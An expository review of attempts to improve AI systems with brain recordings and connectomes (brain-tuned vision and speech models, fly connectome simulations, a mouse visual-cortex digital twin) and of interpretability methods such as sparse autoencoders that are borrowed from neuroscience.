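Mice have poor eyesight, so recordings from monkeys might be more useful for training. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (Safarani, Nix and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of 458 V1 neurons from two macaques that had viewed about 24,000 photographs. The team trained a network to both classify images into 200 categories and predict the neurons' responses. The two tasks shared the network's early layers, so what those layers learned from predicting neural responses could also affect classification. As in the mouse study, the team first trained a model of the neurons and used its predictions as the target.

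They tested the network on 14 kinds of distortion, such as blur and random noise, none of which it had seen in training. They scored each network's accuracy as a percentage of an ordinary network's. The network trained on predicted monkey responses scored 118 per cent, one trained on the real responses scored 109, and one trained on shuffled responses scored 98. If the ordinary network got 20 per cent of the blurred images right, a score of 118 per cent would mean getting 23.6 per cent right.

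The monkey data helped with nine of the 14 distortions but not with simulated weather such as fog and snow. Accuracy on clean images fell from 49.3 to 46.3 per cent. Safarani and colleagues also checked whether the network had just learned to ignore fine detail. That seemed to explain only part of the effect, because the network also put more emphasis on edges and on the objects that people tend to look at. The monkey result may therefore depend more on brain data than the mouse result did, but the team did not test a pixel-based target, so nobody knows how much of the gain one would reproduce.

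Implanting electrodes in monkeys is expensive, so other researchers have turned to electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) used EEG from ten people who had viewed more than 16,000 photographs. They trained 720 networks to both classify the images and predict the EEG, using 24 network designs with separate versions for each person and several random starts. The baseline was the same kind of network trained only to classify.

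The EEG-trained networks were harder to fool with adversarial images, though Guo and colleagues call the gains modest. Networks that predicted the EEG better also tended to gain more robustness, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61. But training on shuffled EEG or random numbers also made the networks more robust, though less than real EEG did. This may be because any second task keeps a network from fitting its first task too closely. That doesn't explain the monkey study, where shuffled responses did not help.

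A network that resembles a brain more closely does not always work better. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) cites a study of 118 vision models in which the more human-like ones tended to resist adversarial images better. But the relationship was complex and depended on how the researchers measured resemblance.

More recent vision work has used EEG or functional MRI. *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (Kapitonova and Ball, 2026) reviews several examples. One is ReAlnet, a 2026 network that matched brain activity and human behaviour better after it was trained to predict human EEG. This makes it a better model of human vision, though not necessarily better at visual tasks. Other teams used functional MRI and reported gains in robustness or in recognising new categories.

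Kapitonova and Ball also mention a dispute about early EEG studies that showed images in blocks. If a person sees all the dogs in one block and all the cars in another, slow drifts in the EEG can reveal the category even if the brain's response to the images does not. A network that appears to have learned from brain activity may then only have learned when each recording was made.

### Brain-tuned speech and language models

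Brain-tuning applies the same idea to speech and text. Researchers take a network already trained on a lot of audio or text and train it further to predict the brain scans of people who heard or read the same material. They call a good match between network and scans "brain alignment", a different concept from whether an AI system pursues its designers' aims. Some also make the separate claim that brain-tuned models might be safer, which remains a hope.

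*Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) tuned three speech models on brain scans of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. Two of the tuned models predicted new scans of language regions about 30 per cent better than their original versions did. All three also did better on most of the practical tasks, which included identifying words and working out the intent of spoken commands. The exception was recognising emotions.

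The study had unusually thorough controls. Training on scans matched to the wrong parts of the stories made the models worse, so the improvement did not come from extra training alone. More training on the audio without scans made little difference. The team also replaced the scans with the internal activity of other AI models. Activity from a larger speech model generally worked less well than the scans, but activity from Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion parameters, worked slightly better on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most.

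Moussa and colleagues conclude that brain-tuning improves how well the models represent meaning. They point out that these two tasks are also the ones that benefit from a text model, which presumably captures more about meaning than about sound. The tasks make this conclusion a little doubtful. One was to detect which speech sounds occur in a clip, and the other was to sort sentences into three groups that the dataset's designers had written to cover different accents and combinations of sounds. Better performance on them may reflect a better representation of how words sound and fit together.

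A follow-up, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025), trained a single model on scans of three people who had each heard about 16 hours of stories. The tuned model predicted brain activity up to 50 per cent better than the original. For a new person, it needed only about a fifth as much scanning to match the original's best performance. This is a substantial gain for neuroscientists, who often have little data from each person.

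The gain for AI was less clear. On the two practical tasks tested, the benefit grew with the amount of brain data until the model matched one tuned on Llama 2. An engineer who wanted a better speech model could therefore have used Llama 2 instead of collecting brain scans.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) instead tested what happens when a model loses its resemblance to the brain. Merlin and Toneva continued training BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama on ordinary text, with an added loss term that penalised any internal activity from which a simple decoder could predict the brain scans. Control models were trained the same way, but with the scans in the wrong order. Merlin and Toneva then compared the models with their controls on more than 200 language datasets and counted how often one was significantly better than the other.

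The models that had lost their resemblance to the brain did worse overall, although the results for GPT-2 were weak or inconsistent. Merlin and Toneva conclude that similarity to the brain is necessary for skill with language, but the evidence shows only that brains and language models represent some of the same information, not that the models need brain data to acquire it. The scans came from people who were reading, so they contain information about grammar and meaning. Removing everything that helps a model predict the scans probably also removes some of its knowledge of language.

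The brain-tuned versions are a better test of what the data can add. They did better than the control models in every setting, but the controls had been through a process that might have damaged them. The brain-tuned versions did better than the original models in most settings and worse in some.

### Motor cortex and a simulated arm

Kapitonova and Ball extended the method from perception to movement. Their data came from the motor cortex of three macaques that had reached for targets in 36 ways. They trained two kinds of network, a recurrent network and a transformer, to move a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The loss was

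*L* = *L*_reach − *αρ*

*L*_reach measures how far the hand ends up from the target. The second term rewards the network for internal activity that resembles the activity of the monkeys' neurons. To calculate *ρ*, the researchers found weighted combinations of the network's units that rose and fell with combinations of the monkeys' neurons, then averaged the correlations. The network needed the recordings only during training.

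The neural data reduced the median error on trained targets by 12.9 to 72.5 per cent, depending on the monkey and the type of network. These are among the largest reported gains from training on brain recordings. For one monkey and the recurrent network, the squared error fell from 61 to 27 square millimetres, equivalent to a drop from about 7.8 to 5.2 millimetres along each axis. It fell only to 50 when the team assigned the neural activity to the wrong reaches, so most of the benefit depended on the correct match.

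The most informative control replaced the monkeys' brain activity with a record of their hand movements. It plays the same role as the pixel similarities in the mouse experiment, because tracking a hand is much easier than implanting electrodes. Neural data gave the lowest error in 10 of 18 comparisons, and movement data did in the other 8. The results varied by monkey, with neural data giving the lowest error in all six comparisons for one, three of six for another, and one of six for the third.

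Kapitonova and Ball also pooled the results across monkeys and networks, and found that neural data were significantly better than movement data on trained targets and on entirely new directions, but not on a third set of targets that the networks had not been trained on. This is better evidence than the mouse study for a specifically neural benefit. It still rests on three animals and a simulated arm, and the difference between monkeys suggests that recording quality matters a great deal.

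In motor cortex, similar patterns of activity tend to be followed by similar changes, a property neuroscientists call low tangling. This makes a small disturbance less likely to send the movement off course. The neural data made the recurrent networks less tangled, although the loss did not directly reward this, and less tangled networks generally made smaller errors. The team thinks this may be why the neural data helped. If so, engineers could add a term for low tangling to the loss and train without the monkey recordings.

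### Why the gains have stayed small

Brain signals are noisy, and in both the mouse and monkey studies, training on predicted responses worked better than training on real ones. But the predictions came from artificial networks, so they include only the features of brain activity that those networks captured. If a brain does something that a convolutional network can't imitate, replacing recordings with predictions will tend to remove it, even though it may be what AI researchers hoped to find.

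The datasets are also tiny by AI standards. The first brain-tuning study used 6.4 hours of stories, less than 0.7 per cent of the amount of audio that two of its three speech models had already been trained on. The third, Whisper, had been trained on 680,000 hours, about 100,000 times the length of the stories. One of the datasets that Merlin and Toneva used covers a single chapter of *Harry Potter*, about 40 minutes of reading at the experiment's pace.

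Ordinary training may already give networks much of what they could gain from brain recordings. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained only to recognise objects could predict activity in the higher visual areas of monkeys. If training on a task already makes a network resemble the brain in useful ways, brain data have less to add. Moussa and colleagues found some evidence for this in speech models, where the benefit of brain-tuning shrank as the models grew. Brain-tuning brought a model with 90 million parameters close to an ordinary one with 320 million, but engineers can usually get that improvement for less money by training the larger model.

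The networks in these experiments were also much smaller than today's leading systems, so the results may not apply to those systems. The largest network that Merlin and Toneva tuned had a billion parameters, and most of the others were far smaller. A gain that shrinks as networks grow from 90 million to 320 million parameters could disappear in a much larger model.

The benefits of brain-tuning were still growing when the researchers ran out of data, which is the best reason to expect further gains. Longer recordings from animals and people in varied situations would probably help more than recordings of more cells, because a mouse can view only a limited number of photographs in an hour, however many cells are recorded.

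## Computer models built from wiring diagrams and recordings

Researchers can train a network designed by engineers on brain recordings, or they can take the design itself from the brain by running a connectome as a network with one unit for each neuron. Several teams have done the latter with the fly since 2024. Sebastian Seung of Princeton, who helped lead the FlyWire project, told The Transmitter that the work was the beginning of "an entirely new field". The models have correctly predicted what many fly neurons do. It is less clear whether fly wiring makes a better AI system than other wiring, and only a few studies have tested this with suitable controls.

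### From a connectome to a running model

Modellers start with synapse counts. Let *n*ᵢⱼ be the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. The signed connection matrix *A* has the entries

*A*ᵢⱼ = *s*ⱼ*n*ᵢⱼ

where *s*ⱼ is 1 if neuron *j* excites its partners and −1 if it inhibits them. Software usually predicts the signs.

A model also needs a rule for how each neuron's voltage changes over time. The simplest common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage rises or falls with its input, drifts back to a resting level when the input stops, and resets after reaching a threshold and firing. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this version for the whole fly brain:

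d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*_rest)) / *T*
d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/*τ*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *g* is the fading effect of recent input, *T* is 20 milliseconds and *τ* is 5 milliseconds. The resting voltage *V*_rest is −52 millivolts and the threshold is −45 millivolts. When neuron *j* fires, the model adds 0.275 × *A*ᵢⱼ millivolts to the *g* of each neuron *i* it connects to.

Suppose a neuron receives 200 synapses from an excitatory neuron and 80 from an inhibitory one. A spike from the excitatory neuron raises *g* by 200 × 0.275 = 55. In each one-millisecond step of the calculation, *g* loses a fifth of its value and *v* moves a twentieth of the way towards −52 + *g*. The table shows what happens if only the excitatory neuron fires, and if both fire together, so that *g* starts at 55 − 22 = 33.

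| Time (ms) | *g*, excitation only | Voltage (mV) | *g*, with inhibition | Voltage (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | −52.0 | 33.0 | −52.0 |
| 1 | 44.0 | −49.3 | 26.4 | −50.4 |
| 2 | 35.2 | −47.2 | 21.1 | −49.1 |
| 3 | 28.2 | −45.7 | 16.9 | −48.2 |
| 4 | 22.5 | −44.6, fires | 13.5 | −47.5 |

The neuron fires after four milliseconds with excitation alone, but when inhibition is added, its voltage peaks at about −46.5 millivolts and it never fires. A full simulation repeats this calculation for every neuron, and each spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to affect the next cell.

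Only the synapse counts in this example come directly from the wiring. Mineault notes that the matrix leaves out the strength of each synapse, how long its signal takes and the electrical properties of each neuron. Modellers take these values from other experiments, guess them or find them by training the model.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu and colleagues gave all 127,400 neurons in their model the same electrical properties, taken from earlier studies. They adjusted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse. They chose it by activating the sugar-sensing neurons and watching MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's extendable mouthpart, the proboscis. At 0.275 millivolts, sugar neurons firing 100 times a second drove MN9 at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

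The team then compared the model's predictions with results from living flies. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight can activate MN9. The team also used light to switch on 106 cell types one at a time. The model predicted that activating 11 of them would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did.

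Some of the model's predictions were new. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracts flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited feeding, but not enough to stop a response to strong sugar, and flies behaved the same way. The model also predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna would not activate a grooming neuron, despite having 78 synapses onto it, and calcium imaging confirmed this. The model suggests that three inhibitory neurons cancel the signal, which would be hard to guess from the direct connection alone.

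The model's errors point to biology that the wiring diagram leaves out. No neuron in the model fires without input, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. Shiu and colleagues think this is why the model missed the role of an inhibitory cell type called Phantom, which may trigger feeding by silencing another inhibitory cell. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea, which seems to work partly through neuropeptides.

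Changing the one fitted number by 30 per cent in either direction made little difference, but it mattered more which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, the false-positive rate in the test of 106 cell types rose from 1 to 16 per cent, and the effect of bitter tastes on feeding disappeared.

### Training a connectome on a task

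Another way to fill in the missing values is to assume that evolution tuned them for some purpose, and to train the model for the same purpose. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network from the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. It has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Shiu and colleagues used one strength per synapse for the whole brain, whereas this model has a separate one for each pair of connected cell types:

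*w*ᵢⱼ = *s* · *α* · *n*ᵢⱼ

The sign *s* and the strength *α* depend only on the types of the two neurons. Each cell type also has its own resting voltage and response time. The model has 734 adjustable numbers in total, while a network of this size without the connectome would need well over a million.

The team trained the network to estimate how objects move in video clips, using ordinary deep learning and no recordings from flies. They trained 50 versions from different starting points and compared the ten best with 26 published experiments. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. They also predicted that the T4 and T5 neurons detect motion, which biologists had taken years to establish.

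Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the full wiring but random values for its adjustable numbers, the model still predicted responses to light and dark but predicted responses to motion poorly. When it was trained with only average connections between cell types, most of its predictions were poor.

Good performance on the task did not guarantee the right mechanism. For one kind of T4 neuron, the 50 versions of the model fell into three groups. The neuron preferred upward motion in the first group, as it does in flies, downward motion in the second, and no particular direction in the third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the second group detected motion almost as well as the first even though its neuron preferred the opposite direction. This is a problem for recovering a brain's exact workings from its wiring and behaviour, but less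 of one for building a working motion detector.

Lappalainen and colleagues think the method works partly because each neuron connects to few others. They tested this on small artificial networks that read handwritten digits, by copying only the pattern of connections and retraining the rest. The activity of matching neurons in the original and the copy had a typical correlation of 0.85 in networks with 10 per cent of possible connections, but only 0.38 in networks with 80 per cent. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case, which is a good reason for connectomics teams to measure synapse strength as well as wiring.

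### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its video showed a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom dust off its antennae and then ate. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company combined three published models: the brain model by Shiu and colleagues, the visual system model by Lappalainen and colleagues, and NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation of the body with 87 joints. Philip Shiu now works at Eon.

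Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes taste and touch signals from the body to the brain model, then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain. Two of them steer, one sets walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, turn commands such as "walk faster" into leg movements. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. Eon calls the visual input "somewhat 'decorative'", because it has little effect on what the fly does.

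News coverage repeated an accuracy figure that makes the demonstration sound like a close copy of a fly. According to RoboHorizon's *EON Uploaded a Fruit Fly's Brain, and It Actually Works* (2026), Eon's founder, Michael Andregg, claimed the fly achieved "91% behavioral accuracy". Eon's technical account gives no accuracy figure. The number matches one in the 2024 paper by Shiu and colleagues, who tested 164 predictions of the brain model, mostly about which neurons respond to a stimulus or trigger a movement, and found that 91 per cent agreed with experiments. That model had no body, so the figure can't show how closely Eon's virtual fly behaves like a real one.

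Even for the brain model, the 91 per cent figure is inflated by easy predictions. Of the 164 predictions, 106 were for cell types that the team switched on with light, and 92 of those did not make the fly extend its proboscis. A model that always predicted "no movement" would have scored 87 per cent on these 106 cell types. Without them, the brain model's accuracy falls to 84 per cent. Eon's announcement, as reposted by Human Progress, instead said that the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy, and Futurism repeated this. The figure probably comes from the same 106 cell types, since the model predicted 101 of them, or 95 per cent, correctly.

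Eon is more careful in its written account than in its publicity. In the account, it calls the fly a "demonstration platform" and accepts that the work does not prove wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour. Shiu conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

### Fly connectomes and video games

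Within days of the male connectome's release in September 2026, programmers had connected it to video games. In one project that Gizmodo (2026) describes, each frame of the shooting game Doom stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and a program turns the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons to encourage learning. In a video from another project, Super Mario jumps and keeps bumping into walls.

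Mineault welcomes the public interest but thinks most of these projects reveal little about fly brains. In some, programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome. Such a controller can learn to play the game as long as the activity it receives carries some information about the screen, whatever wiring produced that activity. Other programmers used backpropagation to adjust the connectome itself, which can turn almost any large network into a game player. Mineault writes that in such cases "the connectome is beside the point".

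Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington illustrated the problem by connecting a model of the roundworm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They used reinforcement learning to train an additional network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked, although worms have no legs. The team called the combined model a "digital sphinx".

Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* agreed with the warning but wanted better evidence. One pointed out that worms crawl in a rhythm, so the additional network may have adapted a real biological rhythm to the fly's legs. Another asked the team to replace the worm's connectome with a shuffled or random network, to test the paper's suggestion that such a network would have worked equally well.

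### Real wiring against rewired networks

A fair test of any of these systems compares the real connectome with rewired networks that have the same number of neurons and connections. The best rewired networks also keep each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. To make one, a program repeatedly picks two connections, such as *a* → *b* and *c* → *d*, and swaps their targets to get *a* → *d* and *c* → *b*. Eon's account of its fly doesn't include this comparison.

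*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the most favourable result for connectomes as AI. It trains a controller built from the fly's wiring to make a simulated fly body walk and fly. It also trains three other networks in the same way: a rewired connectome, a random network, and a standard layered network with more adjustable numbers. The table shows how many degrees each one strayed from the intended direction while walking.

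| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Moderate turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random network | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Standard layered network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The connectome also learned faster. Its connections varied in strength and sign, while those in the rewired and random networks were all equal, but Jin and colleagues report that the connectome still did better when they made its connections equal too. A more serious limitation is that the first stage of training was to imitate a standard layered network that could already walk and fly, so engineers didn't need a connectome to control this body. The body is also a fly's, so the advantage may not carry over to other robots, let alone to language or reasoning.

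Dhiman (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, using the visual network by Lappalainen and colleagues. At first the real wiring seemed much better than a random network, with an error of 0.514 against 0.698 after five training steps. But both networks had started with values already trained for the real wiring. When both started from scratch, the difference almost vanished, and a rewired network that kept each neuron's number of connections did equally well. The study shows that an unfair control can easily make a connectome look special. It does not show that fly wiring is useless, because training lasted only five or ten steps and the rewiring changed at most a third of the connections.

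Results for the fly's internal compass are mixed. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which Yad trained the compass circuit to remember a direction. The real wiring did better than 24 of 30 rewired networks in which each neuron kept the same number of connections, a result that could easily happen by chance. When the task was to keep track of turns, all 30 rewired networks did better than the real wiring.

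Exact wiring seems to matter more in untrained networks. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated the leg circuits of two male flies, with connection strengths fixed by synapse counts. Many rewired networks produced rhythms as strong as those of the real circuits, so a walking-like rhythm is poor evidence that the wiring is right. But the real circuits were better at alternating opposing muscles. On a score where 1 means perfect alternation, one fly's wiring scored 0.31, and none of its 40 rewired networks scored above 0.15. The other fly's wiring scored 0.17, and its rewired networks scored at most 0.08.

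Guan and colleagues traced this alternation to neurons that excite one muscle group and, through another cell, inhibit its opponent. When they reassigned inputs between opposing groups, the alternation disappeared. Charles Sherrington described this arrangement more than a century ago, so roboticists did not need a connectome to learn about it. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports a similar division in fly larvae, where the number and strength of each neuron's connections largely determine the network's overall response, while the exact wiring determines where particular inputs go.

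Rewiring can also give the control network an unfair advantage. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) reports an experiment in which randomised networks evolved better behaviour than a simplified fly connectome. But the usual shuffling methods had sent about a tenth of the output from smell neurons straight to motor groups, a shortcut the fly lacks. The comparison changed when the shuffled networks kept the fly's sensory and motor connections. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) found that rewiring also shortens the paths from sensory neurons to outputs and removes many two-way connections.

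A fly's wiring has to fit into a tiny head, a constraint engineers don't face. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compared real visual wiring with randomised versions that used the same total length of wire. The real wiring was more accurate, but versions that broke the biological limits could be more accurate still. So fly wiring may be a good guide for chips whose connections need to be kept short, but it is unlikely to be the best design for software.

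### A digital twin of mouse visual cortex

Some models use recordings instead of wiring diagrams. In April 2025, Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues from the MICrONS programme published a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex. To build it, they recorded more than 900 minutes of neural activity from eight mice watching videos.

The twin's largest part, the core, is a network that turns a video into visual features and keeps track of how they change over time. Smaller parts correct for where the mouse is looking and take account of its running and pupil size. The last part predicts the activity of each neuron *i*:

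*r*ᵢ(*t*) = *f*(*w*ᵢ · *h*(*p*ᵢ, *t*))

Here *h*(*p*ᵢ, *t*) lists the features at position *p*ᵢ in the visual field at time *t*, *w*ᵢ gives their importance to that neuron, and *f* turns the weighted total into a level of activity. All the mice share the core, so to model a new mouse the researchers keep it fixed and fit only the smaller parts. This takes much less data than training a new twin from scratch.

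Wang and colleagues trained the twin on natural videos, but it also predicted responses to moving dots and artificial noise patterns. Earlier models of this kind often failed on images unlike their training data.

The team fitted the twin to recordings from the mouse whose cortex MICrONS had also mapped. From the values that described a neuron's responses, they could predict its cell type and some features of its shape better than chance, although the model was not trained on anatomical data. A companion study found that neurons with similar response preferences were more likely to connect, even among cells whose branches passed close enough to connect.

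The twin is a simulation rather than an emulation, because its core is an ordinary deep network whose connections don't match the mouse's. Neuroscientists benefit most, because they can test millions of images on the twin and show only the most informative ones to an animal. AI researchers could use the twin's predictions as training targets, as Li and colleagues did with those of a simpler model.

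### The forecast of a simulated human brain

Connectome models of flies are modest compared with what some neuroscientists once promised. At the TED conference in 2009, Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, said that researchers could build a human brain within ten years.

By 2015 Blue Brain had simulated about 31,000 neurons from a young rat's cortex, with about 37 million synapses. That is one neuron for every 2.8 million in a human brain. The simulated neurons were far more detailed than those in the fly models, but nobody had mapped the wiring of that piece of tissue, so the team generated it from statistical rules based on samples of cells.

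In 2013 the European Union chose to fund Markram's larger plan, the Human Brain Project, for ten years, with an advertised budget of about €1 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising the project's narrow focus and its management, and a reorganisation the following year ended Markram's control. By the time the project closed in September 2023, it had spent about €600 million and had not produced a simulated human brain.

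The Human Brain Project produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared platform for data and models, and two brain-inspired computing systems, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. Researchers also built personalised models of the brains of people with epilepsy, and surgeons in France began testing whether these could help them decide where to operate. These models treat whole brain regions as single units, so they require brain scans rather than a map of every neuron.

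One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* cites the "failed Blue Brain mega-project" as a warning that more biological detail may not lead to better understanding. "Failed" is fair for the project's 2009 forecast, but not for all of its work. Markram expected to fill gaps in the data with general rules and computing power. The fly models of 2024 succeeded with much simpler neurons because their builders had the actual wiring and could check predictions in living animals. Nobody has the wiring of a whole human brain or can check a model of one in this way.

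## What interpretability has taken from neuroscience

Some of the tools that interpretability researchers use to study the insides of AI models come from neuroscience, but borrowing a method doesn't require brain data. For example, a researcher can switch off part of a language model, much as a neuroscientist might damage part of a rat's brain, without looking at a recording from a rat. Many interpretability researchers hope to learn whether a model is pursuing the aims its designers intended, which may not be clear from its answers alone. They know every weight in a model and can record every unit, while researchers who run a fly connectome as a model have to guess many of the values it leaves out. Interpretability researchers still find it hard to explain how a large model works.

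### Tuning curves, lesions and concept cells

A tuning curve shows how a neuron's response changes as a stimulus varies, for example as a bar of light rotates. Researchers at OpenAI studied an image-recognition network in the same way. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units that detect curves, each with a preferred orientation, and calls its approach "inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology". Olah has also compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, in an informal note titled *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*.

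Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what an animal can no longer do after that region is damaged. The equivalent in AI is ablation, setting a unit's activity to zero and seeing how the output changes. Olah gives two examples in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Ablating some units of an image generator removed trees or windows from its pictures, and ablating parts of a game-playing agent left it unable to detect one kind of enemy but kept its other skills intact. The term is an analogy with brain surgery, although people might have thought of the method without neuroscience.

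In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported "concept cells" in people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains. One cell responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to hardly anyone else. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found similar units in CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. One of these "multimodal neurons" responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues cited the 2005 study, but they found the units by checking which images activated each one most, a method that didn't depend on the discovery of concept cells.

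### Mixed selectivity and superposition

Most units in a language model are much harder to label than a concept cell. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. This can work if only a few features are present at a time, because they then rarely interfere with one another.

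Bricken and colleagues tried to build networks whose units were rarely active, hoping each would represent one feature, but many units still mixed features. They use a small example to show why this can happen even without superposition. Suppose a network has a single unit that is either on or off, and must predict the next word in four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the unit switches on only in the first situation, the network predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average error, measured as cross-entropy, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit switches on in two of the situations, the network always has to guess between two words, but its average error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the mixed unit.

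In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues showed that many neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex also respond to combinations of things, such as a particular picture during a particular task. They argued that this "mixed selectivity" helps other neurons read out many different combinations. Superposition is a different claim, that a network can represent more features than it has units, which causes some interference. Bricken and colleagues list several fields with deep connections to superposition, including theories of neural coding and compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements when most of the signal is zero. Superposition is therefore better described as resembling mixed selectivity than as derived from it.

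### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

The best-documented borrowing from neuroscience is a method for separating these mixtures. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to explain why simple cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. They trained a model to rebuild small patches of nature photographs by adding together patterns from a learned set, using as few as possible for each patch. The learned patterns looked like short edges at different places and angles, and closely resembled the receptive fields of simple cells. The approach became known as sparse coding.

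A sparse autoencoder does the same with the activity of an AI model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes its mathematical template as basically that of sparse coding, with a network's internal activity in place of images. An encoder turns the activity *x* of a layer into a list of feature strengths *f*ᵢ, which are zero or positive. A decoder then rebuilds the activity by adding up the features' directions *d*ᵢ. In the form given by *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the strengths:

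*L* = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ,  where *x̂* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *λ* sets how heavily the penalty counts, and the formula omits a constant offset for simplicity. Suppose a layer has two units with activity (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activity exactly from the first two, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. If *λ* is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for the first option and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. If that feature is active mainly in legal texts, researchers might label it "law", even though neither unit responds only to law.

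The penalty also distorts the answer slightly. The loss is lowest when the third feature has a strength of 4.95, because the small rebuilding error adds less to the loss than the reduced penalty takes away. Newer versions avoid this, for instance by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer with 512 units. They extracted between 512 and 131,072 features, including ones for Tamil script, HTML code and the wording of software licences. In 2024 their employer, Anthropic, amplified one feature in its model Claude so strongly that the model kept bringing conversations back to the Golden Gate Bridge.

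The researchers who brought sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023 cited Olshausen and Field. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025), an astronomy paper that uses the technique, also says that biological vision originally motivated it. But Olshausen and Field trained their model on photographs and used what was known about simple cells only to judge the result. AI researchers might also have reached the method through signal processing, where engineers were already describing sounds with a few elements from a fixed set by 1993.

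### Comparing representations

Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, can compare two networks of different sizes, or a network and a brain, even though they can't be compared unit by unit. It measures how much each system's responses differ between pairs of stimuli, then compares those differences across systems. Suppose one network's responses to a cat and a dog differ by 0.2, to a dog and a car by 0.8, and to a cat and a car by 0.9. If the differences in another network are 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, both networks rank the pairs in the same order, so they represent the three images similarly. The mouse experiments described earlier used pairwise similarities like these as a training target, while interpretability researchers use them only to compare models.

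*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method from brain measurements to a 2020 study of artificial networks. The connection is clear because Kriegeskorte worked on both. The 2020 study found that networks differing only in their random starting weights could develop noticeably different representations. *Understanding Large Language Models* also describes linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a layer contains some piece of information, as essentially equivalent to a method for decoding brain scans. This shows that the two fields converged on similar methods, but not that AI researchers got the idea from brain scanning.

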